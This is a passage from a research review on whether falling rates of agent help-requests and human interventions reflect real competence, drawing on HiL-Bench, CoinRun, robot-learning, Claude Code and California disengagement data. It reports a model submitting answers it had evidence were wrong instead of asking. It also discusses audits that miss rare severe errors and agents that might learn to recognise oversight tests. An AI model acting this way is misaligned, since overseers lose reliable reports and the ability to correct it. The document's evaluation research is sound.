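| MiniMax-M2.5 | – | 41% | 12% | 19% | 1% / 14% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 / 1.0 | 56% | 18% | 28% | 2% / 5% | 4% |

Small differences near the top mean little. In early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led Trinh and colleagues' online leaderboard with 27.7%, give or take 5.3 points. It shared first place with the next three models, down to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20.3%. The leaderboard did not yet include GPT-5.5.

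The number of questions is a poor guide to their value. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about as many questions per software task as per database task, 4.7 and 4.5. But 54% of its database questions hit a blocker, against 26% of its software questions, so it resolved 61% of the blockers in databases and 35% in software. The three quantities are closely linked. Since a question can resolve only one blocker,

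recall ≈ questions per task × precision / blockers per task.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per database task, and each task had about four blockers. Even with perfect questions, it could have resolved only about a quarter of the blockers, and it resolved 14%.

By the same formula, GLM-5.1's precision and recall imply at least seven questions per task, compared with fewer than five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This casts doubt on the leaderboard page's explanation for why the two models solve about the same share of tasks although Gemini has the higher Ask-F1. The page attributes this to GLM-5.1 asking fewer questions and making better use of the answers.

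Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without noticing a gap. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 used a database column called "economic_resilience" even though its instructions stated that the column didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more gaps but often failed to act on them. In 8 of 20 database failures where it pursued the wrong objective or submitted a result it had reason to distrust, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked. In the threshold model, the GPT models underestimate their own error, while Claude's estimate is sometimes high enough to warrant a question but doesn't lead to one. Both patterns produce too few queries, but they probably need different remedies.

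### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 for each question that hit a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, a hit adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of hitting a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%.

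Trinh and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on 120 tasks of each type and tested them on 30 others. They report that on database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved rose from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved rose from 1% to 7%. Training on one type of task also helped with the other, though less.

Precision and recall both improved. A lower threshold for asking would usually raise recall but reduce precision, because the agent would also ask in more doubtful cases. The model therefore seems to have become better at finding gaps or at wording its questions. However, the test had only 30 tasks of each type, and the model solved only about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

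Changing the instructions can have a larger effect on the number of questions, without any training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave HiL-Bench tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. With its default settings, Codex asked an average of 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of tasks. They then added a tool for asking questions and told the agent that it must ask, that it would fail if it didn't, and that it should not infer answers from the code. It asked 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53%. Making the opposite change halfway through a test would cut the query rate by almost 90%, even though the model had learned nothing.

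The effect also depends on the agent. Similar instructions made Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, ask only 0.9 more questions per attempt and raised its share of solved tasks from 3% to 12%.

### Why HiL-Bench can't measure decay

HiL-Bench compares models with each other and doesn't follow one agent over time. Its results show that GPT-5.3-Codex asks too few questions, but not whether it asks fewer after hours or a month of work on the same project.

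Plotting the number of questions per task in the order the tasks were done wouldn't solve this. By design, the answer to one blocker doesn't reveal the answer to another in the same task, and no blocker can be inferred from the rest of the task. A competent agent would therefore keep asking about 3.8 useful questions per task, however many blockers it had already resolved. This resembles Plaut and colleagues' coin-toss environment, where answers in one region don't help in another.

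A decline would be healthy only if it came from asking fewer irrelevant questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro could reduce its 6.6 questions per database task to about 2.4 without losing recall if it dropped every irrelevant question and no others. Any further decline would mean it was asking about less of the information it needed. To measure decay, a benchmark would need blockers that recur in later tasks, such as a company's definition of an "active customer", as well as new ones that the agent still has to ask about.

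### An agent that asked after going wrong

An agent with a sensible rule for asking may still ask at the wrong moment. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies this in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past monsters to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The trained agent had learned to run to the right, so it often jumped over the coin and kept going. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent learns a goal that matches the true one in training but not afterwards.

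The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, it took the mentor's action for that step. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for deciding when to ask, all based on how unsure the agent was about its next action, and ran each experiment in 1,000 versions of the game. All five rules did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely.

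But the agent asked mostly after it had gone wrong. It rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, and usually asked only after reaching the wall at the far right, where the coin was in training. It may have become unsure only when the level didn't end as expected.

A rule that asked at random, with the same probability on every step, did significantly better than all five. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random questions helped because more of them came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin. They also tried a detector for unusual observations, which beat the five rules but at best did about as well as random asking.

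The query rate barely changed at any setting after the coin moved, so a supervisor watching it would have had almost no sign that anything was different. Trinh and colleagues had set each threshold using the agent's uncertainty during training. At the 20% setting, for example, the agent would ask on 20% of training steps by construction, and it still asked on very nearly 20% of steps after the coin moved.

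To find out why, Trinh and colleagues used the test environment itself to train two more rules for when to ask, which would not be possible in most real applications. With one rule, which used the game's image, the agent asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. With the other, which used only the agent's internal representation of the image, it asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly near ledges, where coins often happened to be. The internal representation apparently contained no information about the coin, because the agent could succeed in training by ignoring it. The theoretical guarantees assume that an agent can detect unfamiliar states, which this agent could not do.

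The study used only one game and one training method. The agent didn't learn from the mentor's answers, so its need for help couldn't decline. Still, the study shows that an agent's uncertainty can stay flat while its errors become far more common.

### Telling the causes apart

Audit queries, a deliberate distribution shift, and a comparison at equal error can help identify why a query rate fell, because each cause produces a different set of results.

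| Cause of the fall | Audited error rate | Query rate after a shift | Queries needed for the same error on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns | Usually falls | Rises | Fewer |
| Confidence rises without learning | Rises | Stays low | As many as before |
| The threshold rises | Rises | Rises less than it should | As many as before |
| Tasks become easier | Stays level or falls | Rises | As many as before |

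#### Audit queries

On each randomly chosen audit step, the evaluator records the action the agent was about to take and compares it with the mentor's. Audits on steps where the agent wouldn't have asked give an unbiased estimate of its error rate on such steps, provided that the mentor is right and the agent can't tell in advance which steps are audits.

Large differences in error rate take few audits to detect. If errors are independent, 100 audits would find about one error at the improving agent's final rate of 1% and about ten at the stagnant agent's 10%. A rule that classified an agent as stagnant after four or more errors would misjudge either agent less than 2% of the time. Confirming that the improving agent's rate fell from 4% to 1% would take about 420 audits at each stage for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. An evaluator who audits 1% of steps would need over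 40,000 steps per stage. At a query rate of 5%, those audits would add about a fifth to the mentor's workload.

Audits can also distinguish overconfidence from a high threshold for asking if the agent reports its estimated chance of error at each step. A calibrated agent is wrong on about 3% of the audited steps where it estimated about a 3% chance of error. An agent that is wrong on 27% of those steps is overconfident. An agent that estimates a 27% chance of error and acts without asking has a high threshold.

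Rare errors are much harder to catch. If errors occur on a share p of unqueried steps, an evaluator needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) audits, or roughly 3/p, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Severe errors on unqueried steps | Audits needed | Unqueried steps, if 1% are audited | Severe errors the audits miss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30,000 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300,000 | About 300 |
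| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 million | About 300 |

The last column is the same in every row because it depends only on the share of steps audited. The agent makes about 300 severe errors by the time an evaluator who audits 1% of steps can expect to have seen one. Auditing 10% of steps would reduce that to about 27, but would triple the workload of a mentor who answers queries on 5% of steps. Audits can measure a frequent severe error in simulation, but they can't protect against one in real use.

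Auditing only recognisably risky actions, such as deleting files, can reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose severe errors occur on 1 in 1,000 unqueried steps, and 80% of those errors involve such actions, which make up 2% of the steps. The severe error rate among these actions is then 4%, so 74 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. These audits can't detect the other 20% of severe errors, which occur on other steps.

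Frequent errors are also easier to find, even if they rarely have consequences. In the coin-toss environment, the agent with 1,000 queries acts wrongly on almost half of all steps, though each error has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Comparing a few of its actions with the mentor's would expose the problem. With an oracle that reported only whether a catastrophe had happened, finding it could take hundreds of thousands of audits.

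#### An introduced distribution shift

After the query rate has fallen, an evaluator can also change the task so that some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong. A sound agent should ask more, learn the new answers and then ask less again. If the rate stays at 5%, the agent either has not noticed the change or has become unwilling to ask.

Fifty steps can be enough to tell whether an agent has noticed the change. Suppose the change should bring a sound agent back to its original query rate of 30%. It would make about 15 queries in the first 50 steps after the change, while an agent that hadn't noticed would make two or three. A cutoff of seven queries would misclassify either agent less than 2% of the time.

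Designing the change takes most of the effort. The evaluator needs a mentor who knows the new answers and a setting in which errors during the change do no harm. It also helps to include a superficial change, such as renaming files. An agent that asks more after every change, even a superficial one, is reacting to novelty and may not know which changes matter.

The CoinRun study is an example of such a test, and Trinh and colleagues' agent failed it. If the agent had queried more at the far wall, the increase would have looked like a sound response, even though the agent had already passed the coin. The evaluator should therefore check whether queries increase before or after the first error.

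A shift test covers only the changes that someone thought to introduce. If developers train agents on similar tests, the agents may learn to recognise the tests and ask more questions only during them. The test also provides little evidence about errors in familiar situations, where an agent may be confidently wrong about something it has never had reason to question.

#### Comparison at equal error

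Two agents' query rates are hard to compare when the agents make different numbers of errors. An evaluator can adjust each agent's threshold until the errors match and then compare the query rates. Trinh and colleagues did the reverse in CoinRun, comparing how well different rules performed at the same query rate.

To get back to 28 errors per 1,000 steps, the stagnant agent would have to resume asking on all 250 steps where it had stopped, so its query rate at equal error is still 30%. The improving agent still asks on 50 steps. If it would be wrong on 27% of those, it could stop asking altogether and make about 23 errors, still fewer than at the start. The agents' identical query curves therefore hide a difference in how much help they need to match their starting error rate, which is as much as before for the stagnant agent and none for the improving one.

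To also rule out the possibility that the tasks got easier, the evaluator can save one copy of the agent early in the run and another late, stop both from learning, and test them on the same tasks. Each copy has to run at several thresholds, and someone has to know the right answers to all the tasks. With five thresholds and two copies, the test takes ten times as many steps as a single run.

Many agents built on language models have no numerical threshold to adjust. Instructions can serve as a rough substitute, but Codex and Claude Code reacted very differently to similar wording, so an evaluator would have to tune the instructions for each agent. Matching agents by number of errors also treats all errors alike, so an agent that makes 28 spelling mistakes would count as equal to one that makes 27 and deletes a customer database.

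## What have falling intervention rates shown in practice?

Intervention rates have often fallen as agents improved, but they don't measure how much help an agent needs. An agent sends a query when it is unsure, whereas an intervention happens only when a person is watching, notices something wrong, and doesn't trust the agent enough to let it continue.

Suppose a person watches a share a of an agent's steps. On the watched steps, they step in on a share h of those where the agent is wrong and, needlessly, on a share f of those where it is right. If the agent is wrong on a share p of all steps, then

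intervention rate = a · (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

The table starts from an agent that is wrong on 10% of steps and a person who watches constantly, catches 80% of the errors, and intervenes needlessly 1% of the time.

| Change | Intervention rate | Steps with an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 8.9% | 2% |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 5.0% | 1% |
| The person watches half as much | 4.5% | 6% |
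| The person watches constantly but is half as ready to step in | 4.5% | 6% |

Halving the person's attention lowers the intervention rate slightly more than halving the agent's errors does, and it triples the number of uncorrected errors. The causes of a falling query rate, such as overconfidence and easier tasks, can also affect the intervention rate, which depends on the person's attention and trust as well.

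Queries and interventions can also replace each other. A person may not need to interrupt an agent that asks before a doubtful step. Interventions could therefore fall because the agent asks more, even if its total need for help stays the same.

### Robots that learn while a person watches

Robotics researchers usually measure interventions as the share of steps on which a person controls the robot. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) reports this share for Sirius, a system for robot arms that keep learning while they work. A person watched the robot constantly and took over with a hand controller when it went wrong or seemed about to. After each round, the researchers retrained the robot on the recorded data, giving extra weight to the human corrections and ignoring what the robot had done just before each takeover.

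In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the share of human-controlled steps fell over three rounds on four tasks, including inserting gears and packing coffee pods. The robot's success rate when working alone rose. They measured it separately, with 100 trials of each saved version in simulation and 32 trials of the most promising version on real hardware. The separate test was essential because the robot and the person together completed every task, so their joint success rate would have been 100% regardless of how good the robot was.

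The share of steps under human control did fall, but the person did about the same amount of steering in each round, because a round ended only when the number of human-controlled steps reached a third of the number in the original demonstrations. If the demonstrations contained 3,000 steps, every round would include about 1,000 human-controlled steps. A fall in their share from 20% to 5% would mean the round had grown from 5,000 steps to 20,000. The person would steer as much as before but watch for four times as long, and the robot would get four times as much done.

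Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of human-controlled steps is a simple measure of workload and that their system still needs constant monitoring. They used only one operator per task, so the results may reflect that person's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk. The measure also leaves out the operator's reaction time before each takeover, which was about two seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions. In a run of 1,000 steps with ten takeovers of 20 steps each, the person controls 20% of the steps, but the robot may have been going wrong on another 15%.

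Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, recorded an even clearer decline with their HIL-SERL system. They measured the share of steps in each attempt that a human controlled, averaged over 20 attempts. On the tasks whose training curves they show, this share eventually fell to 0%. In separate trials after training, the robot succeeded in all 100 attempts at each individual task. The tasks included inserting memory cards and assembling furniture, and most took between one and two and a half hours of training.

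The operators' own habits contributed to the decline. Luo and colleagues describe intervening often at first, then less as the robot's success rate and speed improved. An operator who cut back at the same pace with a robot that wasn't improving could have produced a similar curve. The success trials show that the robot did improve in HIL-SERL, which the intervention rate alone could not have shown.

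Luo and colleagues also trained robots with HG-DAgger, which only imitates human corrections. Its intervention rate did not fall consistently, and the robots it trained were much less successful. On memory-card insertion, for example, they succeeded in 29% of trials. This suggests that the rate can distinguish a learner that improves from one that doesn't. But the comparison is limited evidence because the experimenters aimed to give both methods a similar number of interventions per attempt, so they partly chose the rate themselves.

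An intervention rate of zero does not necessarily mean that a robot can do its task, as one of HIL-SERL's tasks shows. The robot had to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues judged human corrections impractical for this task and gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead. The intervention rate was therefore zero from the first attempt to the end of training. A robot that only imitated demonstrations succeeded in 8% of trials, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials after an hour and a quarter of training.

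### When a second program does the helping

A person's share of control can also fall because automated helpers take over the person's role. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave a robot arm two such helpers. One steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration. The other, called CodePolicy, estimates where the objects are and follows a plan built from ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler learns when to leave the robot's own policy in control and when to call a helper. Each call lowers the scheduler's reward, much as a query penalty would. A person can still take over, mainly for safety.

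The researchers compared this system with HIL-SERL and two earlier systems that also automate part of the help. They measured human control during training and success in 60 attempts per task after training. The table gives averages over five tasks.

| System | Success rate | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
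| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

Lin and colleagues' robot had a human intervention rate of only 0.77%, but it still relied heavily on help during training. Automated helpers and the person together controlled 56.04% of the training steps, slightly more than the person's share with HIL-SERL. The total amount of help was therefore about the same, but nearly all of it came from software. Lin and colleagues say that their system reduces human effort by giving routine corrections to automated helpers, not by minimising help overall.

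The robot also needed CodePolicy's help. In a further test on two of the tasks, success fell to zero on both when CodePolicy was removed. Without it, the robot rarely completed a task unless a person stepped in, so it had almost no successes to learn from. The full system had a human intervention rate of 0.00% on one of these two tasks, folding a towel.

Less human control does not always go with better performance. In a tube-insertion task, a person controlled 0.10% of AutoSERL's steps, compared with 2.58% for UniIntervene++. AutoSERL then succeeded in 80% of attempts and UniIntervene++ in almost 92%.

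The share of time that the robot's own policy spends in control is a better sign of its growing independence. In a ring-moving task, this share rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, while the policy's success rate in separate tests rose from zero to 88.33%. Part of the rise in control came from the scheduler. At regular intervals, the system makes the robot work for a while without the helpers and checks whether it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. After several passes in a row, these unassisted periods get longer, which raises the policy's share of control. The rise still reflects some competence, because the robot has to make progress without help before the periods get longer.

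The unassisted periods work somewhat like audit queries, because they test the robot at times that don't depend on the scheduler's estimate of whether it needs help. Assistance can hide a robot's progress as well as its failures. Lin and colleagues introduced the periods because a scheduler that finds a reliable helper early may keep calling that helper and never collect evidence that the robot has improved.

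### When people step in, and how good their corrections are

Treating interventions as a measure of need assumes that people step in when the agent is wrong and then do better than it would. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. Across 24 runs, people controlled about 40,000 of about 200,000 steps. To judge both the robot and the people, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with a function that estimates the value of every situation and action.

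The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted when people stepped in. Relative to the best available action, the latest action was worth about the same just before a takeover as at other times. Recent progress was a better predictor, since takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or dropped. An agent that makes many small errors but keeps moving could therefore attract fewer interventions than a careful one that pauses.

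Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple model, which predicts an intervention when progress over recent steps falls below a threshold. On held-out data, it identified 61% of the human interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the latest action. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted happened, so most of the timing remains unexplained. The finding may also partly reflect the study's set-up. According to the appendix, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their briefing used similar words, they were partly following instructions.

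The human corrections were often poor. For each action, Teegavarapu and colleagues divided the number of steps left to the goal by the number that would have been left after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations that people gave from the start of a task. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from the goal, a correction with the average ratio would leave it about 63 steps away. Over their full length, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% moved the robot further from the goal.

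In 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant, the person's action had a higher value than the one the robot was about to take. In the rest, the robot's action was apparently at least as good. If so, a large share of the interventions were unnecessary at the moment they happened, even if the robot had been stuck just before.

These figures probably make the corrections look somewhat worse than they were, because the learned value estimate favours the reference policy's way of doing the task. A person who sensibly starts to grasp an object from the left may score badly if the reference policy grasps it from the right. Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that such differences explain much of the gap between the human corrections and the robot's final behaviour. The participants also saw the robot only on a screen and controlled it through a simplified set of movements, so people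 standing beside a real robot might give better corrections.

The size of the drop in interventions also depends on how they are counted. In the same study, a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. The researchers' new method, which treats corrections as hints about where to explore, needed 17 takeovers, compared with 36 for a method that relied more on imitation. That is 53% fewer takeovers, but the share of steps under human control was only 28% lower (18.1% compared with 25.2%). If the two training runs were about equally long, the average takeover was about 50% longer with the new method. After training, the robot completed the task in half of its attempts with the new method and in none with the other, so both measures ranked the methods correctly.

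### Coding agents

People may intervene less with coding agents because they have learned to supervise differently. Anthropic's study of Claude Code gives evidence for both this and an improvement in the agent. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so it's unlikely that they simply stopped paying attention.

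The two figures don't cover the same sessions. The intervention figure is an average over sessions in general, while the success rate covers only the most difficult of four categories. Claude itself sorted the sessions into categories and judged whether each task succeeded. Anthropic doesn't give the actual success rates, so the doubling could be a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%.

The number of interventions per session also depends on how long the session is. Session length can be measured in turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working until it stops. Suppose a session with 5.4 interventions had 90 turns and a session with 3.3 had 33. The count per session would fall, but people would intervene more often relative to the work done, once every 10 turns instead of about every 17.

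In the wider group of Claude Code users, people with more experience let Claude act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often. By default, a user must approve each action before Claude takes it, but can choose to approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupt Claude in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users.

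Whether human involvement rises or falls can depend on whether one counts all human input or only interruptions. Suppose a session has 20 turns of ten actions each. A new user who approves every action would make 200 approvals and, at the average rate, one interruption. An experienced user with full auto-approval would make no approvals and about 1.8 interruptions. Total human input would fall by about 99% and interruptions would rise by 80%, even if the agent is the same.

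Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, whereas new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt. It also cautions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes new users towards approving each action, so some of the shift may come from the product's design. Even without these effects, the trend could overstate how much users learn if those who reach 750 sessions were already different at the start from those who gave up early.

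The length of Claude's turns also shows that autonomy can change without a change in the model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that capability was not the only cause. From mid-January, the longest turns shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have brought different work, so the shorter turns don't show that the models had become less capable.

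Human involvement can be lower on harder tasks. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of those on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. The rate of human involvement is therefore not a reliable measure of how much help agents need.

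Users also interrupt for different reasons, as Claude found when it classified 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which a better agent might need less often. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user changed the requirements halfway through. A fall in the last two would be almost no evidence of a more competent agent.

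### What Claude asks for

Claude's own stops are much closer to queries. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also reports that Claude asks questions more often than people interrupt it, and that its questions increase faster with complexity than their interruptions do. Second-hand accounts sometimes merge the two comparisons. For example, *Claude Code Auto Mode*, by ai-agent-economy, applies the factor of two to the comparison between Claude's questions and human interruptions.

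Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions, however, that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. The finding compares harder tasks with easier ones, not later work with earlier work, so it isn't evidence of query rate decay.

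Many of these stops would remain even if the agent became more competent. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify vague or incomplete requests, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. An agent that learns a user's preferences can ask about them less often, but it still has to ask for passwords it hasn't been given, and it should still ask for approval when the user wants to give it.

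The study covers only one company's models, and the Claude Code data comes mostly from software work. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it. Anthropic says the move from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 builds on this work but examines whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical tasks. The skill of the person directing the agent can also change the intervention rate.

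### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of interventions comes from self-driving cars. For years, California required companies testing these cars on its roads to report *disengagements*. According to the *Final Statement of Reasons* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, the rule covered any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. People often converted the reports into miles per disengagement and took a higher number as a sign of a better car.

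This is risky because the definition is broad. A total can include cases in which the car gives up control, which resemble queries, and cases in which the driver takes it, which are interventions. The total also depends on what a company tells its drivers. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software, and the software causes two dangerous situations for each company. Both companies' drivers take over on those two occasions, but the first company's drivers also take over 18 other times as a precaution, while the second's do so only three other times. The first company reports 500 miles per disengagement and the second reports 2,000.

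The choice of roads has a similar effect, because a car on a quiet highway meets fewer difficult situations per mile than one in a city centre. One company's figures from successive years can't safely be compared either. If the first company in the example told its drivers to be as relaxed as the second company's, its figure would improve fourfold without any change to the software.

Statisticians can correct for some of this. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Min, Hong, King and Meeker treated disengagements as recurrent events, which can happen repeatedly to the same vehicle. They fitted data from four manufacturers with standard software reliability formulas, which are related to the power-law model, and with a more flexible curve made of smooth pieces joined together. The flexible curve is useful because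 it doesn't force the rate to follow a set pattern, such as an endless decline.

An analysis of this kind has to allow for how far each car drives. If λ(t) is the rate of disengagements per mile on day t and x(t) is the number of miles the car drives that day, then

expected disengagements on day t = λ(t) · x(t).

Suppose a car has ten disengagements in 1,000 miles in its first month of testing and three in 200 miles in its last. The count has fallen by 70%, but the rate has risen from 10 to 15 per 1,000 miles. Evaluators of other agents face the same problem when they count interventions per session or per week without recording how much work the agent did.

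A model of the event times can't show why each event happened, however well it fits. Min and colleagues used disengagements as a proxy for the reliability of the cars' software. This is reasonable as long as drivers' instructions and test routes stay much the same. If these change, even a curve that fits the data perfectly would reflect the combined effects of the software and the testing policy.

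The California DMV removed its disengagement reporting requirement because, in its words, the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The change is part of regulations that the state adopted on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that some of the new provisions applied immediately and others follow in stages.

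Companies must replace disengagement reports with reports of test drivers taking over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* mentions comments in favour of this change. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles, hard braking, miles travelled and more details of collisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

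The new definition excludes the precautionary takeovers that made careful companies look bad. But someone now has to decide whether each takeover responded to a failure, and a company that interprets "failure" narrowly will report fewer failures. The figures for hard braking and collisions are a partial check because they don't depend on a driver's decision to step in. If reported failures fell while cars braked hard just as often per mile on similar roads, the fall would be weak evidence that the cars needed less help.

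## How could a benchmark score the decline?

No published benchmark appears to directly score whether an agent's questions become rarer over time. Some benchmarks penalize questions, and others follow an agent through a long series of tasks.

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the closest in design, gives agents tasks in sequence and tracks how many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model reads and writes) each task uses. When GenericAgent repeated the same task, its token use fell by about 68%. OpenClaw's token use barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came between the repetitions. Both agents had success rates between 85% and 96.7%, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference. Jiang and colleagues' argument also applies to queries, but tokens measure an agent's own effort, not the help it gets. An agent that skipped its own safety checks would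 also use fewer tokens.

ATRBench measures whether an agent asks for information it will need later. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Now, Use Later*, created 20 simulated users with 284 hidden preferences between them, such as avoiding crowded events. The agent can ask about these during learning sessions and must later act on them while the user is offline. Eight models scored at least 62 percentage points lower than when they were given the relevant preference, and prompting them to ask recovered at most 15.5% of the gap. Wu and colleagues report the number of questions per learning session and the share that uncovered a hidden preference, but neither figure shows whether an agent asked less as the sessions went on.

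### How YRC-Bench prices help

YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control") has the most developed way of combining reward with the cost of an expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) studies a novice agent that decides at each step whether to act or let an expert act instead. The novice has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are different and it has never worked with the expert before. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen et al., 2025), calls this problem YRC-0.

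With qₜ = 1 on steps where the expert acts, the score for step t is

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · R̄ · qₜ,

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward from the environment, R̄ is roughly the expert's average reward per action, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At α = 1, a novice that always defers earns about zero. Since users may want different prices, Danesh and colleagues test each agent at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1, and take the area under the curve of average return against α. This is an area over prices, not over query budgets. If an agent behaves the same at every price, the curve is a straight line, and the area amounts to a single total at a middling price of about 0.58. The area adds something only for agents that adjust how much they ask to the price.

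The benchmark has 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with a probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, much as it did in the CoinRun study.

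To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained a reference policy by reinforcement learning with access to the test tasks and the expert, which the other methods didn't have. They call this policy an oracle, but the agent doesn't consult it; it serves as an estimate of the best possible performance. duo-ai's *Skyline*, a documentation page on the same problem, explains that a person would make a poor reference because people struggle to judge when an AI agent needs help. Situations that are hard for the agent may look easy to a human.

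Current methods often fell well short of this reference, especially in the video games and robot tasks. Danesh and colleagues traced most of the gap to the candidate rules for asking that each method considers. Replacing these with the reference's own candidates improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments, while choosing perfectly among the existing candidates helped little in most environments. The selection of environments may make Danesh and colleagues' way of choosing among candidates look better than it is, because they left out environments where they couldn't imitate the test conditions well enough during training.

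YRC-Bench doesn't measure how the query rate changes over time. Its score combines rewards and query penalties over an episode, so moving a query from the end to the beginning changes the score only if it changes the rewards. Danesh and colleagues list lifelong coordination and query penalties that vary over time among their open questions.

### Five candidate scores

A benchmark for query rate decay could use one of these scores:

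1. *Adjusted total*: the true reward over the run, minus c for each query.
2. *Budget area*: the average height of the curve of true reward against query budget. The evaluator runs the agent several times with different caps on its queries.
3. *Growth exponent*: the exponent b between two horizons, used alone. Lower is better.
4. *Equal-error query rate*: the query rate late in the run, after the evaluator has adjusted the agent's threshold to give a fixed unqueried error rate. Lower is better.
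5. *Decay with a floor*: the fall in the query rate from early to late, which counts only if the true reward stays above a set level in both stages.

Schulze and Evans use the adjusted total as the return. The floor resembles a rule in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), which proposes personal assistants that would minimise the intervention rate while keeping task quality at or above a baseline. However, that rule compares rates rather than how far they have fallen.

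### Four agents on the same test

Suppose each run lasts 10,000 steps, with an early stage of 1,000 steps and a late stage of 9,000. A right action adds 1 point to the score and a wrong one subtracts 9, so an error leaves the agent 10 points below where acting correctly would have. Each query subtracts 1 point, and the mentor is always right.

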